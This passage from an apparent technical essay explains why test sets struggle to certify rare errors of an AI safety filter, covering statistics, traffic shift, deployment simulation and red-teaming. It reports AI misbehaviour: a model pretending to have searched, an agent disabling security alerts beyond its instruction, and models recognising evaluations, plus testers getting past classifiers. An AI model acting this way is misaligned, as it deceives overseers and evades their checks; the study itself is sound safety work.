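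Loose criteria cause the opposite error, flagging distinct images as duplicates. Vangala and colleagues applied a common image-comparison method to a collection of chest X-rays with no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images because X-rays of the same body part look alike. They switched to a stricter comparison of pixels, which flagged none. But no search for copied images can identify two different scans of the same patient. That requires patient records, which the redistributed brain-scan collections did not include.

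If the training data are secret, an outside tester can check whether the test items are suspiciously easy for the model to predict. Wei and colleagues found that such checks work better the more often a text occurs in the training data, so the checks are weakest for items that occur there only once.

It is safer to collect the test items after the training data are final. The filter's developers can sample traffic from the following weeks, which rules out direct copying of test items into the training data and keeps repeated requests as common as they are in real traffic. This protection ends when anyone adds the sampled requests to the training data for the next version.

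### Choosing the best of many candidates

Even if the model was never trained on the test items, the developers can bias the test by using its results to choose the model. Suppose they test m versions of the filter on the same n harmful requests and release one that misses none. The limit on that version's miss rate has to allow for the chance that it missed none by luck.

A version with a true miss rate above U gets a perfect score with probability at most (1 − U)^n, which is less than e^(−nU). The probability that at least one such version gets a perfect score is at most the sum of these probabilities, or m × e^(−nU). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for U gives

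U = ln(m/0.05) / n.

For a single version the numerator is ln 20, the familiar 3.0. The table shows how it grows.

| Versions tested | Limit at 95% confidence | Harmful requests needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 2,995 |
| 20 | 6.0/n | 5,989 |
| 1,000 | 9.9/n | 9,899 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8/n | 16,803 |

This is the Bonferroni correction used earlier for separate groups, but it requires far fewer extra test items here because all the versions share the same ones. Choosing among 1,000 versions takes 3.3 times as many harmful requests as testing one. Leaving out the correction is a serious mistake. Without it, any version with a perfect score on 299 requests would get a limit of 1%. If 1,000 versions all had a true miss rate of 1%, about 50 would get a perfect score. At a true rate of 1.5%, about 11 still would, and the limit would be wrong for all of them.

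The count m has to include every version that someone tested and discarded. Each threshold counts as a version too, unless the developers use a procedure designed to certify a threshold, which a later section describes.

Roth found that, without a correction, choosing among model configurations by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. A seed only sets the random choices made during training, so nearly all of the second gain is luck. That gain disappeared in datasets with at least 5,000 rows, but a plain random sample of the filter's traffic would need 50 million requests to include 5,000 harmful ones.

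### Reusing a test after seeing its results

The formula for m versions assumes that the developers list them all before the test. In practice, they often test one version and use the result to build the next, which statisticians call adaptive reuse.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading a reused held-out set can be. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed related to the label in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out half was 63%, because each attribute had matched the held-out labels slightly by chance and combining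 them added up these chance matches.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns about the held-out data. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score and reveals nothing else. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it stops returning scores after a set number of such cases. Thresholdout prevented the false gain in the same experiment.

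Thresholdout is badly suited to rare errors. It guarantees accuracy within a chosen tolerance, and the number of test items it needs grows with the inverse square of that tolerance, as in Hoeffding's bound. For a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 4.8 million items. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues allowed the two scores to differ by about 4 percentage points, which is 40 times a limit of 0.1%.

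Another of their arguments works better for zero-error tests. If everything the developers have learned from the test fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k versions they could build next, and a correction can cover them all. Suppose they test up to 20 versions in turn, learn only whether each one passed, and stop at the first pass. When they build the fifth version, they know only that the first four failed, so they would have built the same version whichever test items caused those failures. The 20 versions could therefore have been listed in advance, and the numerator is 6.0.

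If the developers also see the number of misses, the worst-case limit on a test with 2,995 harmful requests rises from 0.2% to about 5%. Each result can take 2,996 values, so after 19 results there are up to 2,996^19 possible versions, and the numerator rises to about 155. Real developers are unlikely to exploit the counts so thoroughly, but the certificate must hold even if they do. If they read the requests that the filter missed, they learn so much that the correction becomes useless.

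### Repairing a failure and rerunning the test

Reading the misses is also the natural way to improve a filter. Suppose the filter fails on 200 rare kinds of disguise, each used in 1 in 100,000 harmful requests. Its miss rate is 0.2%, so a test of 2,995 harmful requests should find about six misses. The developers study them, retrain the filter until it handles those six kinds, and run the same test again.

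The filter now gets a perfect score, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% for its miss rate. But 194 of the 200 kinds still get through, so the true miss rate is 0.194%. The repair removed every failure the test could detect but only 3% of the failures in use. The perfect score was almost certain in advance, whether or not the rest of the filter had improved.

Rerunning the test shows whether the repair broke something that used to work. The old filter had six misses in 2,995 requests, which gives an exact binomial limit of 0.40%. If the repair adds flags without removing any, the new filter catches everything the old one caught, so the same limit applies to it. The developers need fresh test items to claim a lower limit.

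### Retests of much-used benchmarks

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, so adaptive reuse should have visibly inflated accuracy on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

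Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy on the new test images mainly to those images being slightly harder, a form of distribution shift. Roth, like Vangala and colleagues, cites the drop as the result of a decade of overfitting. But if researchers had merely adapted their models to the old test images, newer models should have gained little on the new ones. Instead, each point of progress on the old images went with 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

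*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows how harder images could have entered the new set. To match the difficulty of the old set, Recht and colleagues had shown each image to about ten people, asked whether it contained the named object, and selected new images with the same approval rates as the old ones. Ten answers measure approval only roughly, and the new images came from a pool with many poor candidates, some of which got high approval by luck. In the paper's simple model, with plausible settings, ten answers per image would make the new set resemble a mixture of 71% well-matched images and 29% unfiltered candidates.

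"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" reports that when 40 people judged each image, average approval was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correction for this bias, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. That remainder has to include all the effects of reuse, along with those of any other differences between the two sets. Every matched retest has the same limitation, because its makers can match only what they measure, and only as precisely as they measure it.

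Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner comparison because the organisers divide one test set into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

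There are exceptions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with large gaps between public and private scores. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that even the Ladder, a scoring method designed to prevent overfitting, allowed severe overfitting when the test sample was small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) provides an example of a small, heavily used test. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if contestants had listed all 10,000 entries in advance, a perfect score would support an upper limit of about 11.5% on the error rate, compared with 3% for a single entry.

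### Whether reuse is as harmless for rare errors

None of these retests measured errors as rare as the filter's misses. The ImageNet models were wrong on at least 17% of the old images, and the margin of error on the new set was about 1 percentage point. That retest could not have detected an effect of 0.1 percentage points, which would double a miss rate of 0.1%. The retests also showed mainly that reuse preserved the ranking of models, but a certificate gives an error rate, which can be wrong even if the ranking is right.

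Luck also matters more when errors are few. If a model's true error rate is 25%, its measured rate on ImageNet's 50,000 images will typically be within 0.2 percentage points of that, a relative difference of less than 1%. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% will miss 3 of 2,995 harmful requests on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.7, and it will miss none 5% of the time. If the developers test 20 equally good versions whose misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Versions of one filter tend to miss the same requests, which lowers this chance, but measuring by how much would require testing them on many more harmful requests.

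The developers can avoid the problem by making all their choices on one set of harmful requests and testing only the final version on a second, unused set, where the numerator is 3 again. For a limit of 0.1%, two sets of 2,995 harmful requests contain almost exactly as many requests in total as one joint test of 20 versions needs. If there are more versions, or if the developers make any repairs along the way, the second set is the better use of the labels.

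## When deployed inputs differ from test inputs

Even if the developers collect fresh requests, label them correctly and test one final version of the filter once, the resulting limit applies only to the distribution they sampled. Traffic can change between the test and deployment.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the classifier flags about 0.1%. In January it flags 5%. The classifier is the same, so the patients must have changed, but it is impossible to tell from the unlabelled X-rays whether the classifier is still accurate without making assumptions about what has stayed the same.

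### Three ways for traffic to change

Sometimes only the prevalence of harmful requests changes, while the mix of requests within each class stays the same. Researchers call this label shift. The miss rate and the false positive rate then stay the same, as in the earlier test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, because the filter's decision depends only on a request's content.

Other measures can change a lot. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, the filter receives 100 a day, catches 90 and misses 10. It still wrongly flags about 19,100 harmless requests, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 4.5% to about 0.5%. The share of passed requests that are harmful falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, which looks like a tenfold improvement even though the filter is no better.

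In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule does not. In the earlier example, disguised requests grew from 20% to 80% of harmful ones, and the miss rate rose from 10% to 40% even though the filter handled each kind of request as well as before. Error rates within a narrow kind of input stay the same under such a change, but averages over several kinds may not. Slightly harder photographs had a similar effect in the ImageNet retest.

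The relation between input and label can also change. Suppose the operator revises its policy so that 1,000 daily requests that used to count as harmless now count as harmful, and the filter passes all of them. The filter now misses 1,100 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 55%. The requests and the flags are the same as the day before, so nobody can discover the higher miss rate without new labels.

| What changes | What stays the same | Test results that still hold |
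|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The mix of inputs within each class | Miss rate and false positive rate |
| Inputs | The labelling rule | Error rate on each narrow kind of input |
| Labelling rule | The inputs | Only the share of inputs flagged |

Real changes are often mixtures, and it can be hard to tell which assumption fits. Lipton and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient coughs. In an epidemic, pneumonia causes coughing as often as before, but a coughing patient is much more likely to have pneumonia. Anyone who assumed that only the number of coughing patients had changed would underestimate how common pneumonia is.

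If only the prevalence has changed, a method from Lipton and colleagues can estimate the new prevalence from the share of inputs the classifier flags. For a two-way classifier, the method uses the same arithmetic as the Rogan-Gladen correction and has the same weakness when positives are rare. A tenfold fall in harmful requests would lower the filter's daily flags from 20,000 to about 19,200. A fall in the false positive rate from 0.191% to 0.183% would have the same effect, even if prevalence stayed constant.

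### Reweighting the test results

If the developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it by weighting each test item x by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is its probability in the test distribution and q(x) its probability in deployment. This is importance sampling again, except that the difference comes from a change in traffic rather than from the developers' choice of how to sample. In the example with disguised requests, each disguised test request gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each plain one gets 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The filter missed half of the disguised requests, which made up 20% of the test, so its weighted miss rate is 4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 40%, which matches its miss rate in deployment.

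Reweighting requires the labelling rule to stay the same and every kind of input that occurs in deployment to have had some chance of appearing in the test. If a kind of request is entirely new, p(x) is zero, and no weighting of the test items can represent it.

Even when both conditions hold, reweighting reduces the number of usable test items. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) obtain an exact limit by discarding items at random. They keep each item with probability w(x)/b, where w(x) is its weight and b is the largest weight. The exact binomial bound applies to the remaining items because they are a random sample from the new distribution, but on average only n/b of the original n are left.

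Suppose the filter misses none of 2,995 harmful test requests, of which 599 are disguised. The limit on its miss rate is 0.1%. If 80% of harmful requests in deployment are disguised, four times the share in the test set, b is 4. To match that mix, the developers keep all the disguised test requests but only one in 16 of the plain ones. That leaves about 749 requests and raises the limit to 0.4%. If some kind of request grew from 1 in 10,000 harmful requests in the test set to 1 in 100 in deployment, b would be 100, about 30 requests would remain, and the limit would be nearly 10%.

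Developers usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Park and colleagues account for errors in these estimates by computing a range for each weight and using the worst case within the ranges. They applied the method to classifiers that output a set of possible labels, where an error means that the set omits the true one. On nine shifts in image data, the method kept the error rate within the permitted limit, while several earlier methods did not. However, their example permits an error rate of 10%, and small mistakes in the weights matter much less at that level than at one in a million.

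### How far apart two error rates can be

Traffic can also change in ways that nobody has noticed or measured. The general limit on how much this can raise the error rate uses the total variation distance, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

If the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions of input and true label pairs is d, the probability of any event differs between them by at most d. This includes the event that the classifier is wrong, so an upper limit of U on the error rate under the test distribution becomes U + d in deployment. Without further assumptions, this limit cannot be improved, because the inputs that have become more common may be exactly those the classifier gets wrong.

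The addition hardly matters for common errors, but it overwhelms a small limit. The table shows the effect of a distance of 0.01%.

| Limit on the tested distribution | Limit after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.01% | 1.002-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1-fold |
| One in a million | 0.0101% | 101-fold |

Adding a feature could cause a shift of this size. Suppose the filter is certified to have an overall error rate of at most one in a million, based on 3 million requests without an error. The operator then adds a feature, and 1 request in 10,000 is now of a new kind that the filter always gets wrong. At 10 million requests a day, the certified rate would mean at most 10 errors a day, but the new requests alone cause 1,000. The certificate was correct for the old traffic, and a larger test on that traffic would not have revealed the new errors.

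The developers could try to show that no such shift has occurred. To rule out new kinds of request at a rate above one in a million, they would need about 3 million recent requests with nothing new among them, as many as the original test required. They would also need a way to recognise a new kind of request. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples.

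A narrower distance counts only the differences that affect how often two classifiers of the same type disagree. It is easier to estimate, but the resulting bound has an extra term, the lowest total error that any one classifier of that type could achieve across the two distributions. Measuring this term requires labels from deployment, and the term itself would have to be below one in a million to certify an error rate below one in a million.

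A certificate with a looser limit can remain true after some change in the inputs. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) certified an error rate of at most 5% on the photographs that an image classifier was confident enough to accept. Under one acceptance rule, the error rate on accepted test images was 2.05%, so it could probably rise by two percentage points without exceeding 5%. Gogulapati still restricts the guarantee to independent draws from one population and does not extend it to arbitrary shifts.

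### Forecasting from earlier traffic

Operators with records of past use can study how much traffic changes in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well conversations with one version of ChatGPT predict the behaviour of the next. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. As with a classifier's test set, the inference applies a rate measured on earlier traffic to later traffic, but the rate here is of misbehaviour by a model that writes answers, as graded by another model, rather than of classification errors.

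The method, deployment simulation, has four steps.

1. Draw conversations at random from the previous model's traffic and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have a grading model mark each answer for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of answers marked in a category is the forecast for that category.
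4. After the release, apply the same grading to real answers and compare the rates.

The same grader marks both sets of answers, so an accurate forecast does not show that the grader is right. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can still match the rate measured after release.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with an older OpenAI test that uses prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the older test did so in 7 (54%). The gap is narrower when smaller changes are included, with simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

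Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation makes the forecasts look more precise than they were. Rates for GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers, and with a range that wide, forecasts can put the categories in roughly the right order while missing individual rates by a large factor. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

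A much simpler forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. It assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model, GPT-5.2. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Simulation was also closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

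The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would stay the same would have given a forecast too low by a factor of only about three.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was available. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, one day before they first looked at the outcomes. After later corrections to the comparison data, simulation beat the older test in six of nine categories, down from eight.

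### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from real use. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new answers to conversations from its own deployment. Any difference from the real rates then had to come from the simulation or from chance. They also compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to older conversations with GPT-5.2, which isolated the effect of the changed conversations.

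Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product. They have since fixed the software. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That factor is a useful measure of ordinary change in traffic from one release to the next. An error of that size would be tolerable in a forecast, but it could turn a miss rate of 0.1% into one of 0.25%. The factor also comes from 20 known categories in a chat product whose purpose stayed the same, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the product is put to a new use. Within a single deployment, rates in a typical category varied more from week to week than they did between neighbouring releases, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest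 sampling the most recent conversations.

Simulation still requires large samples. OpenAI says that simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Williams and colleagues also used real traffic to limit the possible rate of kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, found no new kind, and concluded that none occurred at a rate of 0.003% or more. Their limit is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they assumed that the audit would notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The conclusion depends on the audit never overlooking a kind that occurs ten times. One past case supports this assumption,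 since a similar audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the simulation with WildChat correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

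*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can separate a common failure from a very rare one, but they are far too imprecise for a certificate.

The errors were also largest where the old conversations differ most from current use. In the six categories most relevant to models that carry out tasks with tools, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the collection has hardly any long tasks to give more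 weight to.

### Failures that appeared only in use

A new kind of task can expose failures that no earlier test contained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use. The model's persistence was part of the cause, because a model that keeps working on a problem has more opportunities to take an unwanted action.

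OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example from internal use that a tester would have been very unlikely to invent. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought the instruction included monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

Classifiers can fail in a similar way when another part of the system changes. Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and an update to that model can change those numbers. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues imitated such a change by perturbing the embeddings, rotating them by about one degree. The classifiers' AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell by only 14%, and they made 72% of their errors with high confidence, so an operator watching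 for uncertain predictions would have noticed little. A real update may do less damage, but a certificate for such a classifier should name the versions of both the classifier and the language model.

### Inputs chosen to defeat the classifier

Traffic also changes because of the filter itself, since some people choose requests that they expect it to fail on. These requests depend on the filter, so no random sample of earlier traffic can represent them.

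The original filter misses 10% of harmful requests. If someone rewords a harmful request ten times, and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. That person can then reuse the successful wording or share it. A kind of request that was nearly absent from the test may soon make up much of the harmful traffic because the filter misses it.

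For this reason, a filter's behaviour on ordinary traffic is almost no evidence of how it will perform against determined adversaries. Cunningham et al. reported that their filter refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which shows that it rarely inconveniences ordinary users. But a program that refused requests at random at the same rate would stop almost no attacks.

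The evidence about adversaries came from paid testers who tried to get past the filter. Cunningham et al. counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They report both kinds of result for four systems.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
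| Previous generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single new classifier | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The previous generation refused more ordinary traffic than the other versions and had more vulnerabilities per attempt. The final version had the fewest per attempt, but its rate is based on a single discovery, which is weak evidence. Even if the attempts were independent, the exact 95% upper limit on that rate would be 0.024 per thousand attempts, above the 0.019 that testers observed for the previous generation.

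The attempts are not independent either, because testers learn from each refusal. The number of discoveries per attempt therefore describes what particular people achieved with a particular amount of effort, not the chance that an attacker will succeed. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the regular programme found no such attack on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Reports on adversarial testing should therefore include who the testers were and how long they worked, instead of a miss rate calculated from their results.

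### Models that recognise tests

A test can also fail to represent deployment because the model can distinguish testing from deployment. The evidence for this comes from models that write answers or carry out tasks, but a filter built from a language model might have the same ability.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model did best in each of three commercial families. The scores partly reflect how the test was built, since which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.

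Conventional tests can be much easier to recognise as tests than simulated conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

These percentages also give minimum values for the total variation distance. The probability that GPT-5.2 classifies an input as an evaluation differs by at least 93 percentage points between conventional tests and real traffic, so the distance between them is at least 93%. For simulated conversations, the difference is only about 0.3 points, but that is still thousands of times larger than one in a million, and a better detector might find a larger difference.

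A model that recognises a test may still behave as it does in real use. If it behaves differently, the test can overestimate or underestimate how well it behaves in real use. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so those tests made the models look worse than they were. Models with better test results still tended to do better in real use.

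Outside evaluators have become reluctant to draw conclusions from good results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often stated that it was in a test. Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

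If a model can detect that every item is a test, adding more items of the same kind does not help, because even 3 million items without a failure limit only its failure rate on inputs it detects as tests. The items have to become more realistic, which is hardest for tasks that involve tools. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the tools' responses and a second model pick which of two recordings was real. At first the second model picked the simulated recording in only 11.6% of pairs. Once the simulating model had access to the original recording, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI warns that a test environment that one generation of models classifies as realistic may be easy for the next generation to detect as artificial.

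## Errors too rare for a test set to bound

An upper limit on the error rate may not tell the operator enough, even if all five premises of the certification argument hold, so that the labels are correct, the test items are fresh and traffic never changes. For a high-stakes error, the operator needs to know whether the filter will make even one while it is in use, and that depends on how many decisions it will make.

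### The chance of any error

If a classifier errs at rate p, independently on each input, the probability of at least one error in N decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is close to Np when Np is small, so keeping the chance of any error to d requires a rate of at most about d/N. By the rule of three, a test of n items without an error limits p to 3/n at 95% confidence. Setting 3/n equal to d/N gives

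n = 3N/d.

The filter handles N = 10 million items a day. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of any error in a day, the filter must classify 600 million test items without an error. That is 60 days of traffic, and people have to label all of it.

At any volume, the test set must be 60 times as large as the traffic it covers, so covering a year takes 60 years of traffic. Restricting the claim to misses does not shorten the wait. The operator then needs only 60,000 harmful test requests to cover one day, but at 1,000 a day these also take 60 days to arrive. If the operator accepts only a 1% chance of an error, the test set must be 300 times as large as the traffic it covers.

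The filter also has to pass the test. To have a 95% chance of handling 600 million requests without an error, it could average no more than about one error in three years of traffic.

An error-free test supports only a very weak claim about a future period of the same length or longer. If the filter runs for one day without an error, the operator can be 95% confident only that its chance of another error-free day is at least 5%.

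That figure is pessimistic, because the true error rate is probably well below the upper limit. A Bayesian calculation averages over all the possible rates instead. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, and after n correct decisions the density at rate p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Multiplying this by (1 − p)^N, the probability of N more correct decisions, and integrating over p gives

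(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

When N equals n, this is about one half. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the same result for software that runs continuously, based on Littlewood's earlier work with Lorenzo Strigini. After a period without failure, the software has only a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. For a 95% chance, the failure-free test has to be 19 times as long as the period it covers, which is 190 million requests for one day of the filter's traffic.

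That is a third of the earlier figure, but the saving depends on the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025) examined how much in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Under a uniform prior, a 99% chance of handling the next 46 inputs correctly requires 4,602 error-free tests. They then divided the possible error rates into three ranges and looked for the least favourable prior that gives each range the same probability as the uniform prior does. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where they drew the boundaries between ranges. Most of the apparent evidence had come from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which had no justification.

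### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers face the same problem when they test software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a program meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

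Running inputs faster than they arrive in use might save testers time. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

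The requirement applies to the whole flight, so a program that receives fewer inputs per flight can meet it with a higher error rate per input. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can measure even extreme reliability when a system receives inputs very slowly in use but can be tested very quickly. They expect few such systems in their field, because programs that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and because checking an answer often takes longer than computing it.

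Although classifiers are quick to run and developers can run many copies at once, the filter resembles flight control software more than the favourable exception. This is because it receives about 116 requests a second, more than the fastest system in the table, and checking its answers takes longer than producing them. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per request, labelling 600 million requests takes 5 million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work.

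A test set comes closer to bounding the rare errors of a classifier that makes few decisions. If the classifier decides 100 cases a year, bounding the chance of an error in a year at 5% takes 6,000 labelled cases, which a small team can manage. But that many real cases would take 60 years to arrive, so the testers need another source of realistic ones. Littlewood describes how engineers used simulation to test the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software acts only when the plant needs it to, and 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. The engineers ran a test of that size. The nuclear industry has long been able to simulate such conditions accurately, but the developers of a chatbot filter have no comparable model of what people will type.

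### Repairs and second filters

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the testing problem. One is to test the program, fix each fault that appears and project the improvement forward. In one of their examples, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which roughly a third of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of use, so removing one of them would hardly improve the program.

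The other way is to combine several programs that different teams wrote for the same task and take a majority vote. Suppose three programs each fail on one run in a million, and each runs once a second. If they fail independently, the vote has about a 1 in 100 million chance of going wrong per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

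Two filters that each miss 1 in 1,000 harmful requests would together miss one in a million only if their misses were independent. They may not be, because a disguise that defeats one filter may well defeat the other. A second filter can make the system much safer, but testing the pair directly for a miss rate of one in a million still takes 3 million harmful requests without a joint miss, as many as testing a single filter for that rate.

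### Safety that shows only in use

The same problem arises for self-driving cars, with less extreme numbers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Showing that it is 20% safer takes about 5 billion miles if fatalities occur at a rate near that limit.

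A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 250 miles a day, would cover about 275 million miles in a year. A large operator can therefore collect this evidence, but a fleet of that size is already a deployment, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

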